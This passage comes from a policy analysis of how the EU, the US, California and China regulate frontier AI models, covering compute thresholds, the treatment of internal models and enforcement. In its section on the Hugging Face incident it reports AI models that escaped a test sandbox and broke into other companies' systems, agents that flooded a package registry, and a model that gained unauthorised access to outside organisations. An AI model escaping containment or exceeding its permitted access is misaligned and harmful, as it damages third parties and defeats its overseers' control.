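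The right to rebut the presumption makes an outdated threshold more tolerable. A provider whose model has fallen far behind the most capable ones can ask to leave the tier, and the Commission can look at the evidence for that model instead of raising the threshold and releasing every model below it. This works well for a dozen cases but less well for hundreds, and the provider has to meet the tier's duties while it waits. Heim and Koessler suggest another option, which is to pair compute with capability tests to catch the most capable models, or with the number of users to catch the most widely used.

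The Commission has moved slowly on updating the compute threshold. It planned to brief EU governments on an update in September 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the following months. The amending act of July 2026 postponed several of the AI Act's deadlines but left the threshold at 10^25.

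## Can a model be highly capable and still fall below the compute threshold?

It can, because developers can make a model more capable without adding much training compute. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that o1-mini could outperform many leading models in coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's vetoed SB 1047. A few months after o1's release, another small model, o3-mini, matched o1 in both subjects.

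These examples show that a model trained with less compute can be more capable than one trained with more, at least in some subjects. Any compute threshold that separated such a pair would cover only the weaker model. The examples don't prove that the American threshold covered the wrong models. No known model had reached 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the larger models that o1-mini outperformed were below the threshold too.

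Legislators who want the threshold to track capability therefore have to count more than the main training run, or adjust for what the count leaves out.

### Four ways to save training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates the effect of four techniques and proposes a counting rule for each. It was written with the AI Act and President Biden's executive order in mind, while the order was still in force.

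Fine-tuning moves some of a model's training compute to a stage that a law may not count, though it doesn't necessarily reduce the total. The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning compute counted. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that visibly improves a model. In the scaling study they used, loss varied by about 1% by chance, so an improvement had to reach about 2% to stand out. That took 14.4% more compute. They rounded this up and proposed counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

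Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute, so this rule would spare regulators a lot of work. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. But the rule also creates a second threshold, for how much fine-tuning counts. In the earlier example, fine-tuning that added 14% took a model from 9 × 10^24 FLOP to just over the EU's threshold, but this rule would ignore that 14%. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on practical tasks using only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

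The second technique is to reuse an existing model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Related methods, called kickstarting and reincarnation, use a trained model to speed up another model's trial-and-error training. One kickstarted model needed about a tenth as many training steps to match a model trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reuse can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

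That figure looks high for distillation. Some of the paper's examples measure how much smaller the student model is than its teacher, not how much compute distillation saves in reaching the same performance. In the paper's chart of distilled language models, the best ones matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving.

They suggest two possible rules for reused models. A law could cover every distilled model whose teacher is above the threshold, even if the developer never sells the teacher. Or it could lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^24 FLOP in the EU. If reuse actually reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 2.5, the second rule covers too much. A distilled model that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP would be about as capable as an ordinary one that took 5 × 10^24, which is half the EU's threshold. The law would still treat the distilled model as one of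 the most advanced.

In model expansion, the developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and trains the larger network, which learns faster because part of it is already trained. Estimates of the reduction in training compute range from 20% to 76%. If it is 50%, a model that would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch takes 8 × 10^24 and falls below the EU's threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower that threshold to 5 × 10^24 for expanded models, or to 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest reductions.

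The remaining technique is to use more inference compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers requests. The model can reason for longer, or it can produce many answers and software can pick the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request can replace using about 100 times more training compute. Most abilities stop improving beyond that point. In mathematics and coding, though, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute, perhaps because software can often check which of many attempts is right.

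They would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training and add it to the total. Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and would normally use about 10^11 per request. If its developer raises that to 10^14, the law would treat the model as if it had taken 10^26 FLOP to train. (Their own example uses 10^15, which is a ten-thousandfold increase, but they count it as a thousandfold.)

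### How good are the estimates?

Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that their savings figures come from experiments designed for other purposes. Several of the experiments are also old for the field. The kickstarting result dates from 2018, and one of the distillation examples, TinyBERT, is a small language model from 2020. Savings on models of that size may not carry over to a model that takes a million times more compute to train.

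The inference estimates come from an analysis published in 2023, before o1. Developers now train models specifically to reason at length, so those estimates may understate what extra inference can do. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the same ratio as an illustration, without measuring it again. It suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in one design might take only 10^24 in a design that uses more inference. The o3-mini result is newer and concerns models people actually used, but the exact saving can't be calculated without their training figures.

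A legislature could reasonably conclude from this that the savings are real and sometimes large, but it would have a harder time justifying a specific figure such as "ten times" or "76%" in a statute.

### What counts as training?

Even without adjusting for savings, somebody has to define training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a law would have to settle:

- Does the compute used to generate artificial training data count?
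- If a run fails and restarts from an earlier saved point, does the repeated work count twice?
- Does compute spent on an experimental method count if the method brings no improvement?
- If a model goes on learning after release, does all the compute used to run it become training compute?
- If a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is a new model built on that design covered too?

They accept that these questions can be answered, but worry that the many possible answers could lead two states with the same written threshold to cover different models.

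Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A company that privately generates 100 samples of artificial data and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. It need not count failed experiments in generating such data if it discards the results. The guidelines have no express rule on restarted training runs, but a provider could argue that the lost work contributed nothing to the finished model.

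It is less clear whether compute used for continual learning counts toward the threshold. The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute refers to work done before deployment, but the Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life and to include any used to update its parameters. Under the Commission's approach, a model that keeps learning from its users could cross the threshold after release.

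The hardest question may be whether to count the compute an AI system uses to do research. The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to better training methods. If an AI system does the research and applies the lesson itself, the exclusion no longer clearly covers it. But counting that research could add a large part of a company's compute to the model's total.

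| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment under the Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning by the provider | Detectable gain from about 15% more compute | Counts in full |
| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Training of the teacher does not count, but generating private data does |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less | Training of the original small model counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
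| Extra inference | About 100 times less, and more in mathematics and coding | Does not count when the model is only answering users |

The largest gap in the compute threshold is its treatment of distillation. Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The company then uses the teacher to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generation takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, so this adds 10^24 FLOP. Training a student model with 50 billion parameters on ten trillion tokens, including the teacher's, takes another 3 × 10^24. The student's official total is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold, because it excludes the 4.5 × 10^25 used to train the teacher.

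The Commission has a decent reason for not counting the teacher model's training compute. If it counted, a tiny model distilled to run on a phone would fall into the top tier even if it could do very little. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule, which covers a student model whenever its teacher is covered, has the same problem. In the United States, New York's March 2026 amendments dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act, according to Maldonado. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a proposed Arizona bill that would cover them.

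The Commission also accepts estimates that the provider honestly believes are accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. This error is small compared with a possible tenfold saving from distillation, but it matters for models close to the threshold.

### When another company modifies the model

Fine-tuning by the original provider counts as part of developing the same model, so the provider can't restart the compute count by calling each stage a new model. But under the Commission's indicative criterion, another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses compute "greater than a third of the training compute of the original model".

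If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A company that modifies the model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP does not become a provider, while one that uses 1.1 × 10^25 does. Because the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the new one is too. The second company must notify the Commission and meet the top tier's duties, but its documentation only has to cover the modification.

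If the modifier does not know how much compute the original took and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses the legal threshold for the original's tier instead. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company that used 9 × 10^24 would be over this limit only because it neither knew nor could estimate the original's compute. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask for the figure, but the original's provider may prefer not to disclose it.

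The one-third criterion is also well above the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos expect a detectable improvement. If an original model took 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP and another company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. The addition is only 24% of the original, so the modifier does not become a provider under the criterion, and the original model remains below the threshold. Unless the Commission steps in, it seems nobody would owe the top tier's duties for the modified model.

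The Commission set the figure high to exclude ordinary fine-tuning, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion. It described the criterion as primarily forward-looking and may change it. The criterion is not binding, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In principle, the Commission could therefore treat a modification below the figure as a new model if the change were dramatic enough.

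### Evasion or ordinary efficiency?

All four techniques save money, so a company would want them even if no law mentioned compute. Distilled models, for example, cost less to run and answer faster. New designs bring similar savings. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn mention Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as conventional models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If that reduction held for the largest models, one that would have taken 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train could take about 8 × 10^24 and fall below the EU's top tier, even if its developer wasn't trying to avoid the AI Act.

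The case that developers deliberately stay below the threshold rests mostly on incentives. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that companies may have a reason to keep models just below a threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn imagine developers stopping training at the threshold and releasing worse models as a result. Neither work gives an example of a company that has done this.

A company is probably most tempted to stay below the threshold when a small cut in compute would avoid a large expense, as it would for a company whose only advanced model needs 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A company with several models far above the threshold would save less, because it needs a safety team and testing procedures for those models anyway.

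If many companies were deliberately keeping training compute under the threshold, models should bunch just below 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders would struggle to see this because they mostly have only rough estimates of training compute, but the European Commission could check the real figures.

A ban on structuring a training run to avoid the law might deter a company that stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and records its reasons in an email. It would do nothing about a company that found a way to train with less compute. If the aim is to cover dangerous models, the second company matters just as much, and companies like it may be far more common.

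### Can better rules repair the threshold?

Cumulative counting works well when a developer splits one large training effort into stages. The EU already uses it, and it is an improvement on the American executive order. But it only counts the compute developers use, and most of the difficulty arises because they now need less compute to reach the same capability.

Counting inference compute would address part of that problem. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a single measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. If a thousandfold increase in inference compute is equivalent to a hundredfold increase in training compute, the logarithm of inference compute gets a weight of two-thirds. The paper calls the measure imperfect. For example, it keeps rising with inference compute even after most abilities have stopped improving. A regulator would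 also need to know how much compute each request uses. Customers can often choose this amount, so the same model might be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another.

An early draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second criterion would have covered efficient models regardless of the technique that made them efficient. California's legislators removed this clause, which would have required developers to predict benchmark results and to know what a 10^26 model from 2024 could do, when no such model was known to exist.

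Updating a compute threshold cannot separate two models that used the same compute when only one is dangerous. Regular updates can keep the threshold from covering hundreds of ordinary models, or lower it as training becomes more efficient. California's Department of Technology, for example, must assess the state's definition by 1 January 2027. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Ball and Ramakrishnan expect even a well-maintained threshold to become a worse guide as other methods account for more of the progress.

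Designating models by tested capability addresses the problem directly, and the AI Act allows it for models below 10^25. The distilled student in the example could enter the top tier this way if it performed as well as the most advanced models. The delay is a serious drawback, because the extra duties apply to a designated model only once the Commission informs its provider, when the model may have been on sale for months. They apply to a model that crosses the compute threshold from that moment, possibly before training ends. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if finding a dangerous property brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look for it.

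Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that critics expect too much of the thresholds. Heim and Koessler, for instance, would use compute only as a first filter to pick out models for closer testing. *Beyond Training* describes a similar position in the recent literature, that thresholds need to be combined with capability tests and monitoring after release. On this view, catching some harmless models matters little, because testing will clear them.

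Using a compute threshold as a filter for testing is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover too much. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that they miss capable models, since nobody is obliged to test models below the threshold. A threshold that leads to testing should therefore sit well below the level at which heavy duties begin. The EU has a similar lower threshold of 10^23, above which most providers must document their models' evaluation results and give them to the AI Office on request. The Office could use those documents to find candidates for designation, but it would have to choose which of hundreds of models to ask about, and providers of open-source models below the top tier do not have to keep such documents.

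## Does it matter how a model is deployed, or whether it is released at all?

A model's training compute is the same whether its developer sells access through an app, publishes the weights or never releases it. But the deployment channel affects who can monitor the model, change it and switch it off. Lawmakers can use the channel to decide whether a law applies, or to vary the duties it imposes for models it already covers.

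| Channel | What the provider controls | What a regulator can see |
|---|---|---|
| App | The model, its filters and who has an account | The app itself, plus any records it can demand |
| Programming interface | The model and who may use it, but not the software customers build | The model's answers, but not every product built on it |
| Downloadable weights | Very little after release, apart from the licence terms | The whole model, but not what most people do with it |
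| Use inside the company | Everything | Whatever the company reports or the law lets officials inspect |

In-house use is the hardest case for a law built around products, because there may be no product.

### Is an in-house model on the market?

The AI Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. For general-purpose models, its scope provision mentions only placing on the market. An in-house tool for ranking job applicants can therefore be regulated as a system, but it is unclear whether the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to the model inside it.

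Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. Similarly, the European Commission's guidelines count in-house use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. This follows Recital 97 of the Act, which exempts a company's own model only when neither condition holds.

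*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) makes a fuller legal case that the Act covers models used in-house. Under Recital 97, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service. Most serious in-house uses involve a system, because a model needs software around it to do much useful work. Pistillo adds that the "commercial activity" required by the Act's definition need not be a sale, since another EU regulation uses the phrase for goods that a firm uses in its own business. Excluding in-house general-purpose models would also mean that the Act applied to a weak specialised tool in a company's office but not to the company's most capable model.

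The contrary reading is that a company that never supplies its model to anyone has no model duties under the Act. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary whose title means roughly "When unreleased AI models come to the law's attention", reaches this conclusion by combining three of the Act's definitions. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the definitions of a provider and of placing on the market both depend on the model becoming available there. The commentary calls this a structural gap. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, likewise described the Act as "product legislation" in Soares's *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026).

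The Commission's position is more persuasive because Recital 97 exempts only some in-house models, which would be unnecessary if all of them were already outside the Act. The narrow reading does fit the ordinary meaning of "market" better, and Pistillo concedes that a very broad reading would remove most of the difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

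Pistillo's argument about systems is also limited, because the model duties "should in any case not apply" to the internal processes that Recital 97 exempts. Building the model into a software system cannot bring those processes back under the Act, so the dispute is then about which processes are essential to a product or service.

| In-house use | Commission's reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
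| Checking posts on the company's social media service | Model duties apply | No model duties |
| Ranking the company's job applicants in the EU | Model duties apply | Only the duties on the system apply |
| Laying out the staff newsletter | No model duties | No model duties |
| Helping to build the next commercial model | Unclear | No model duties |

The last row matters most. Andrš notes that AI companies have already said their systems are heavily involved in AI research. If a model does much of the work on its successor, the company will struggle to argue that this work is inessential to its business. The company could reply that its engineers built earlier models without that help.

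### Research and testing

The company might also rely on the Act's research exemption, which covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because the recitals distinguish scientific research from research aimed at products. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction. It defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

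By analogy with chemicals regulation, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but a model that improves a company's training methods would not. The analogy helps to distinguish models by purpose but is less helpful on scale, since nobody has said how much compute corresponds to a tonne of chemicals. Pistillo also points out that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider.

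Another provision excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or a system enters service. Yet the Commission told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of the large pre-training run until the model is retired. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* mentions one way to reconcile the two. A company that plans to release a model in the EU would be bound by the duties throughout development, but the AI Office could enforce them only after launch. If that is right, a company that abandons a model before launch may never face enforcement over it.

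Even the broad reading requires some connection with the EU. Pistillo suggests that this could be staff using the system in a European office, or people in Europe using output from a system that runs elsewhere. A foreign company that kept both the model and its output out of Europe would have a much better case that the Act does not apply to it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models. According to the company's technical report, which Andrš quotes, the internal model "had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". OpenAI (2026)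 had earlier described the model as a research prototype "never intended for public release".

This model had no customers, app or programming interface, yet it helped to damage another company's systems. A rule that applies only once a model reaches the public would have taken effect too late, or not at all.

OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but LawAI explains that the company could have argued it owed no report if the internal model had acted alone. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI had released it on 9 July, while the incident was under way but before the models compromised Hugging Face. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm to which a system leads "directly or indirectly", so Sol's part was probably enough to bring the incident under the Act. The report then also had to include relevant information about the internal model.

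Lawmakers wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI systems, before they added duties on models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI thinks "property" probably means physical objects, which would leave out a break-in to a company's computers. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents, but a company could challenge that interpretation in court.

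In another incident, in May 2026, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office. Soares says the Act required a report, while LawAI suggests that uncertainty about what the duty covers may partly explain why OpenAI didn't file one. Either way, a regulator that relies on companies to report what happens in-house also relies on how they interpret the law.

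The remedies also suit released products better than internal ones. The AI Office can ask a provider to recall a model, take it off the EU market or limit access to it there, but a company cannot withdraw a model that it never released. OpenAI had already deactivated and encrypted its internal model. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested that regulators spell out other measures, such as restricting models' internet access until the company has fixed the safety problem. Such restrictions would be much more useful for in-house models than a recall.

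California's SB 53 avoids the argument about markets by explicitly covering internal use. Large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their most capable models internally, and send summaries of these assessments to the state's emergency services office. But according to LawAI, a developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face often won't have to be reported. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

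### Who answers for published weights?

A company that publishes a model's weights lets outsiders test it without permission, but gives up most of its power to correct it. The AI Act mainly reduces paperwork for open-source models. Below the systemic-risk tier, it lifts their documentation duties and doesn't require providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.

The Commission reasons that these models help research, and that a provider that publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage has already been quite open. The copyright policy and the summary of training content remain compulsory because published weights reveal little about the data used to train them.

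A model qualifies for the exemption from documentation duties only if its licence lets people access, use, modify and redistribute it. Under the guidelines, a licence fails if it allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement once a product passes a certain number of monthly users. The provider also loses the exemption if it makes users buy support before they can get the model. The licence may still forbid uses that would seriously endanger public safety, if the restrictions are proportionate. These conditions make it harder for a company to avoid the duties by calling an ordinary commercial release "open".

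The exemptions for open models stop at the systemic-risk tier, where the provider of an open model has the same obligations as the provider of a closed one. It must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, including after release. This is difficult for a provider that cannot monitor copies of the model or add a filter to them. In practice, the provider has to do most of the useful work before publication, while it can still decide to withhold the weights.

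Responsibility for the copies depends on what people do with them. If a developer uploads its model to a site such as Hugging Face, the developer, not the site, is the provider. A company that builds the model into a product is responsible for the resulting system. Someone who modifies the model usually has no duties for the model unless the change passes the one-third compute threshold.

The Commission defends this line by arguing that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risks. By implication, the provider should foresee the effects of many smaller modifications, including cheap retraining that removes a model's safeguards. It is reasonable to expect this before release. After release, the only party with model duties may be a company that does not know who holds the altered copy. When a customer fine-tunes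 a model through a programming interface, the company can at least see this and refuse.

A developer can also supply a model outside the EU and clearly exclude its use on the EU market. If another company nevertheless builds the model into a European product, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. This ensures that someone is responsible, but the company may be unable to comply, because it would have to publish a summary of training data it may never have seen.

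### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls that would make the deployment channel decisive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including ones involving models, agents and computing clusters. They are among 40 additions to China's export catalogue. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), the government would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and require a licence for the other 26.

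The draft also selects models by capability. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies the most highly ranked models as a target. But whether a model's owner needs permission also depends on how the model is deployed. The controls cover deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) cites a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, which confirmed that this holds even when the online service runs on a controlled model.

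Suppose a Brazilian bank wants to use a restricted Chinese model. The controls apply if the developer installs the model on the bank's own servers, but not if the bank sends its questions to servers in China, even though the answers may be exactly the same.

Whether this is a flaw depends on the government's goal. If it wants to keep the technology in China, the distinction makes sense, because a customer using an online service never receives the weights. The protection is incomplete, since a foreign company could collect the model's answers and use them to train a smaller model, a process called distillation. But if the government wants to stop foreigners from misusing the model's abilities, the gap is much larger, because a criminal needs only the model's answers. The developer can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but the export controls don't require it to.

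A chatbot company can serve foreign users from China with little loss, but a bank or hospital may refuse to send confidential records there. The draft would therefore move some business from foreign servers to online services run from China and stop some of it altogether.

EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that an interim version of the rules has required companies to register some transfers in advance since 16 October. Within a week, according to the same state-affiliated account, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. So far, then, the rules have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights.

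### From another product to another channel

A rule triggered by how a model is offered can stop companies from avoiding regulation by switching products, if the rule covers enough channels. Under the AI Act, a company that closes its app but offers the same model through a programming interface or as a download still has a model on the market. China's draft names fewer channels, so a company can offer the same capability through one that the controls don't cover.

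In-house use remains the main gap in a broad list, but companies will seldom choose it just to escape regulation. The company in the earlier example earned 100 from a capability and spent 30 on compliance. If it keeps the model to itself, it saves the 30 but gives up the 100. It could have used the model internally either way, so secrecy would have to be worth more than 70. The gap therefore matters most for models a company never meant to sell, like OpenAI's research prototype, or isn't yet ready to sell. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

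Lawmakers could close most of this gap by making the duties begin with a large training run and using the deployment channel only to adjust them. A company would have to test a model especially thoroughly before publishing its weights, monitor accounts if it offers the model through a programming interface, and report serious incidents if it uses the model in-house. The Commission's guidelines already partly do this by starting a model's lifecycle at pre-training. The drawback is that the law would also cover models that never leave a laboratory, so legislators would need a clearer research exemption than the AI Act now has.

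## What has happened where governments enforced rules on whole models?

The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after those duties began to apply. By then the American government, which has no statute on capable models, had made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models and pressed OpenAI to hold back another. The EU has a detailed law but a short record of enforcing it, while the United States has acted more drastically under criteria it has mostly not disclosed.

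### What the Commission can do

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the four articles of the Act that give the Commission its powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information. Article 92 lets it demand access to a model to evaluate it, or have outsiders do the evaluation. Article 93 lets it order a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

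The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, which is 5% of its turnover, so the maximum is proportionally heavier for the smaller company.

A provider also risks a fine if it refuses access to a model or gives false, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission needs this power because the provider holds most of the evidence about a model's safety. Before it orders anything under Article 93, the Commission normally holds a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can make any commitments the provider offers binding. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but it has not yet done so.

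Stan's earlier *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. Epoch AI had counted 33 models at or above the EU's compute threshold by June 2025, so the unit had about one employee per model even on that old count. It has help from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which by 10 September was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But 36 people cannot repeat the companies' own safety tests on every model, so they will have to judge many models from documents.

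National authorities, which supervise most other companies' AI products, are further behind. According to Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, only eight EU governments had told the Commission by March 2026 that they had set up a single contact point for this work. The deadline was August 2025.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. The letters were titled "Simple request for information".

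Accounts of who received the Commission's requests differ, largely because they covered two different subjects. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* draws on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner. It reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Virkkunen said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

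The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about safety and security. Its questions covered how they prevent people or an AI from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler confirms that providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

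The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said it had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. Cornelißen reported that, as of mid-September, the Commission had still not said whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received a formal request, so outsiders cannot be sure that the August letters went to those two companies.

By October the EU AI Office had sent information requests to both OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face incident and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Office asked for further details, including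 how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what each company had changed afterwards.

Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that the AI Office could open formal proceedings in December or wait until January. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

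Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The companies replied anyway, so the Commission obtained information without anyone having to resolve the question. But a company could challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which might then have to decide when an in-house model counts as being on the market.

The requests concern the model and the company's handling of it, so a provider can't avoid them by moving the model from one product to another. So far they have placed no burden on ordinary users, and Cornelißen points out that they create no new duties for companies that build Claude or GPT into their own products. But if the Commission restricted a model under Article 93, every European product that relied on it would be affected, even a hospital's X-ray tool that had never caused any trouble. Cornelißen advises software firms to make it easy to switch models, and cites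 the American action against Anthropic as an example of how quickly access can end.

### A secret capability threshold

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which applies to "covered frontier models". It defines these models by a capability threshold, whereas the state laws use compute thresholds. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified process to test models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the level at which a model becomes covered. The NSA runs the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

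A model trained with modest compute could therefore be covered if it were very good at hacking, but a larger model whose only dangerous capability was in biology apparently would not be.

The order also sets up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) explains that the government gets up to 30 days with a covered model before the developer gives it to other "trusted partners". A draft in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. The trusted partners then get early access, partly to make critical infrastructure more secure. This is a good reason for a delay, because if a model can find flaws in the software that runs a power grid, the grid's operators should be able to use it before criminals do.

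The government also has some reason to keep the tests secret. Developers could train their models to pass or fail published tasks, and a detailed list of hacking tasks might help attackers. But the government could keep the tasks classified and still publish the general kinds of ability it tests and the level that matters. A company can calculate its training compute in advance, but it needs the government to tell it where it stands relative to a classified threshold.

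The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covers, who is allowed to see it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

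The Commission can demand access to the same American models, so a developer could face contradictory instructions from Washington and Brussels if the US restricts companies from sharing models abroad. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra in September suggests that the framework does not block all such sharing.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

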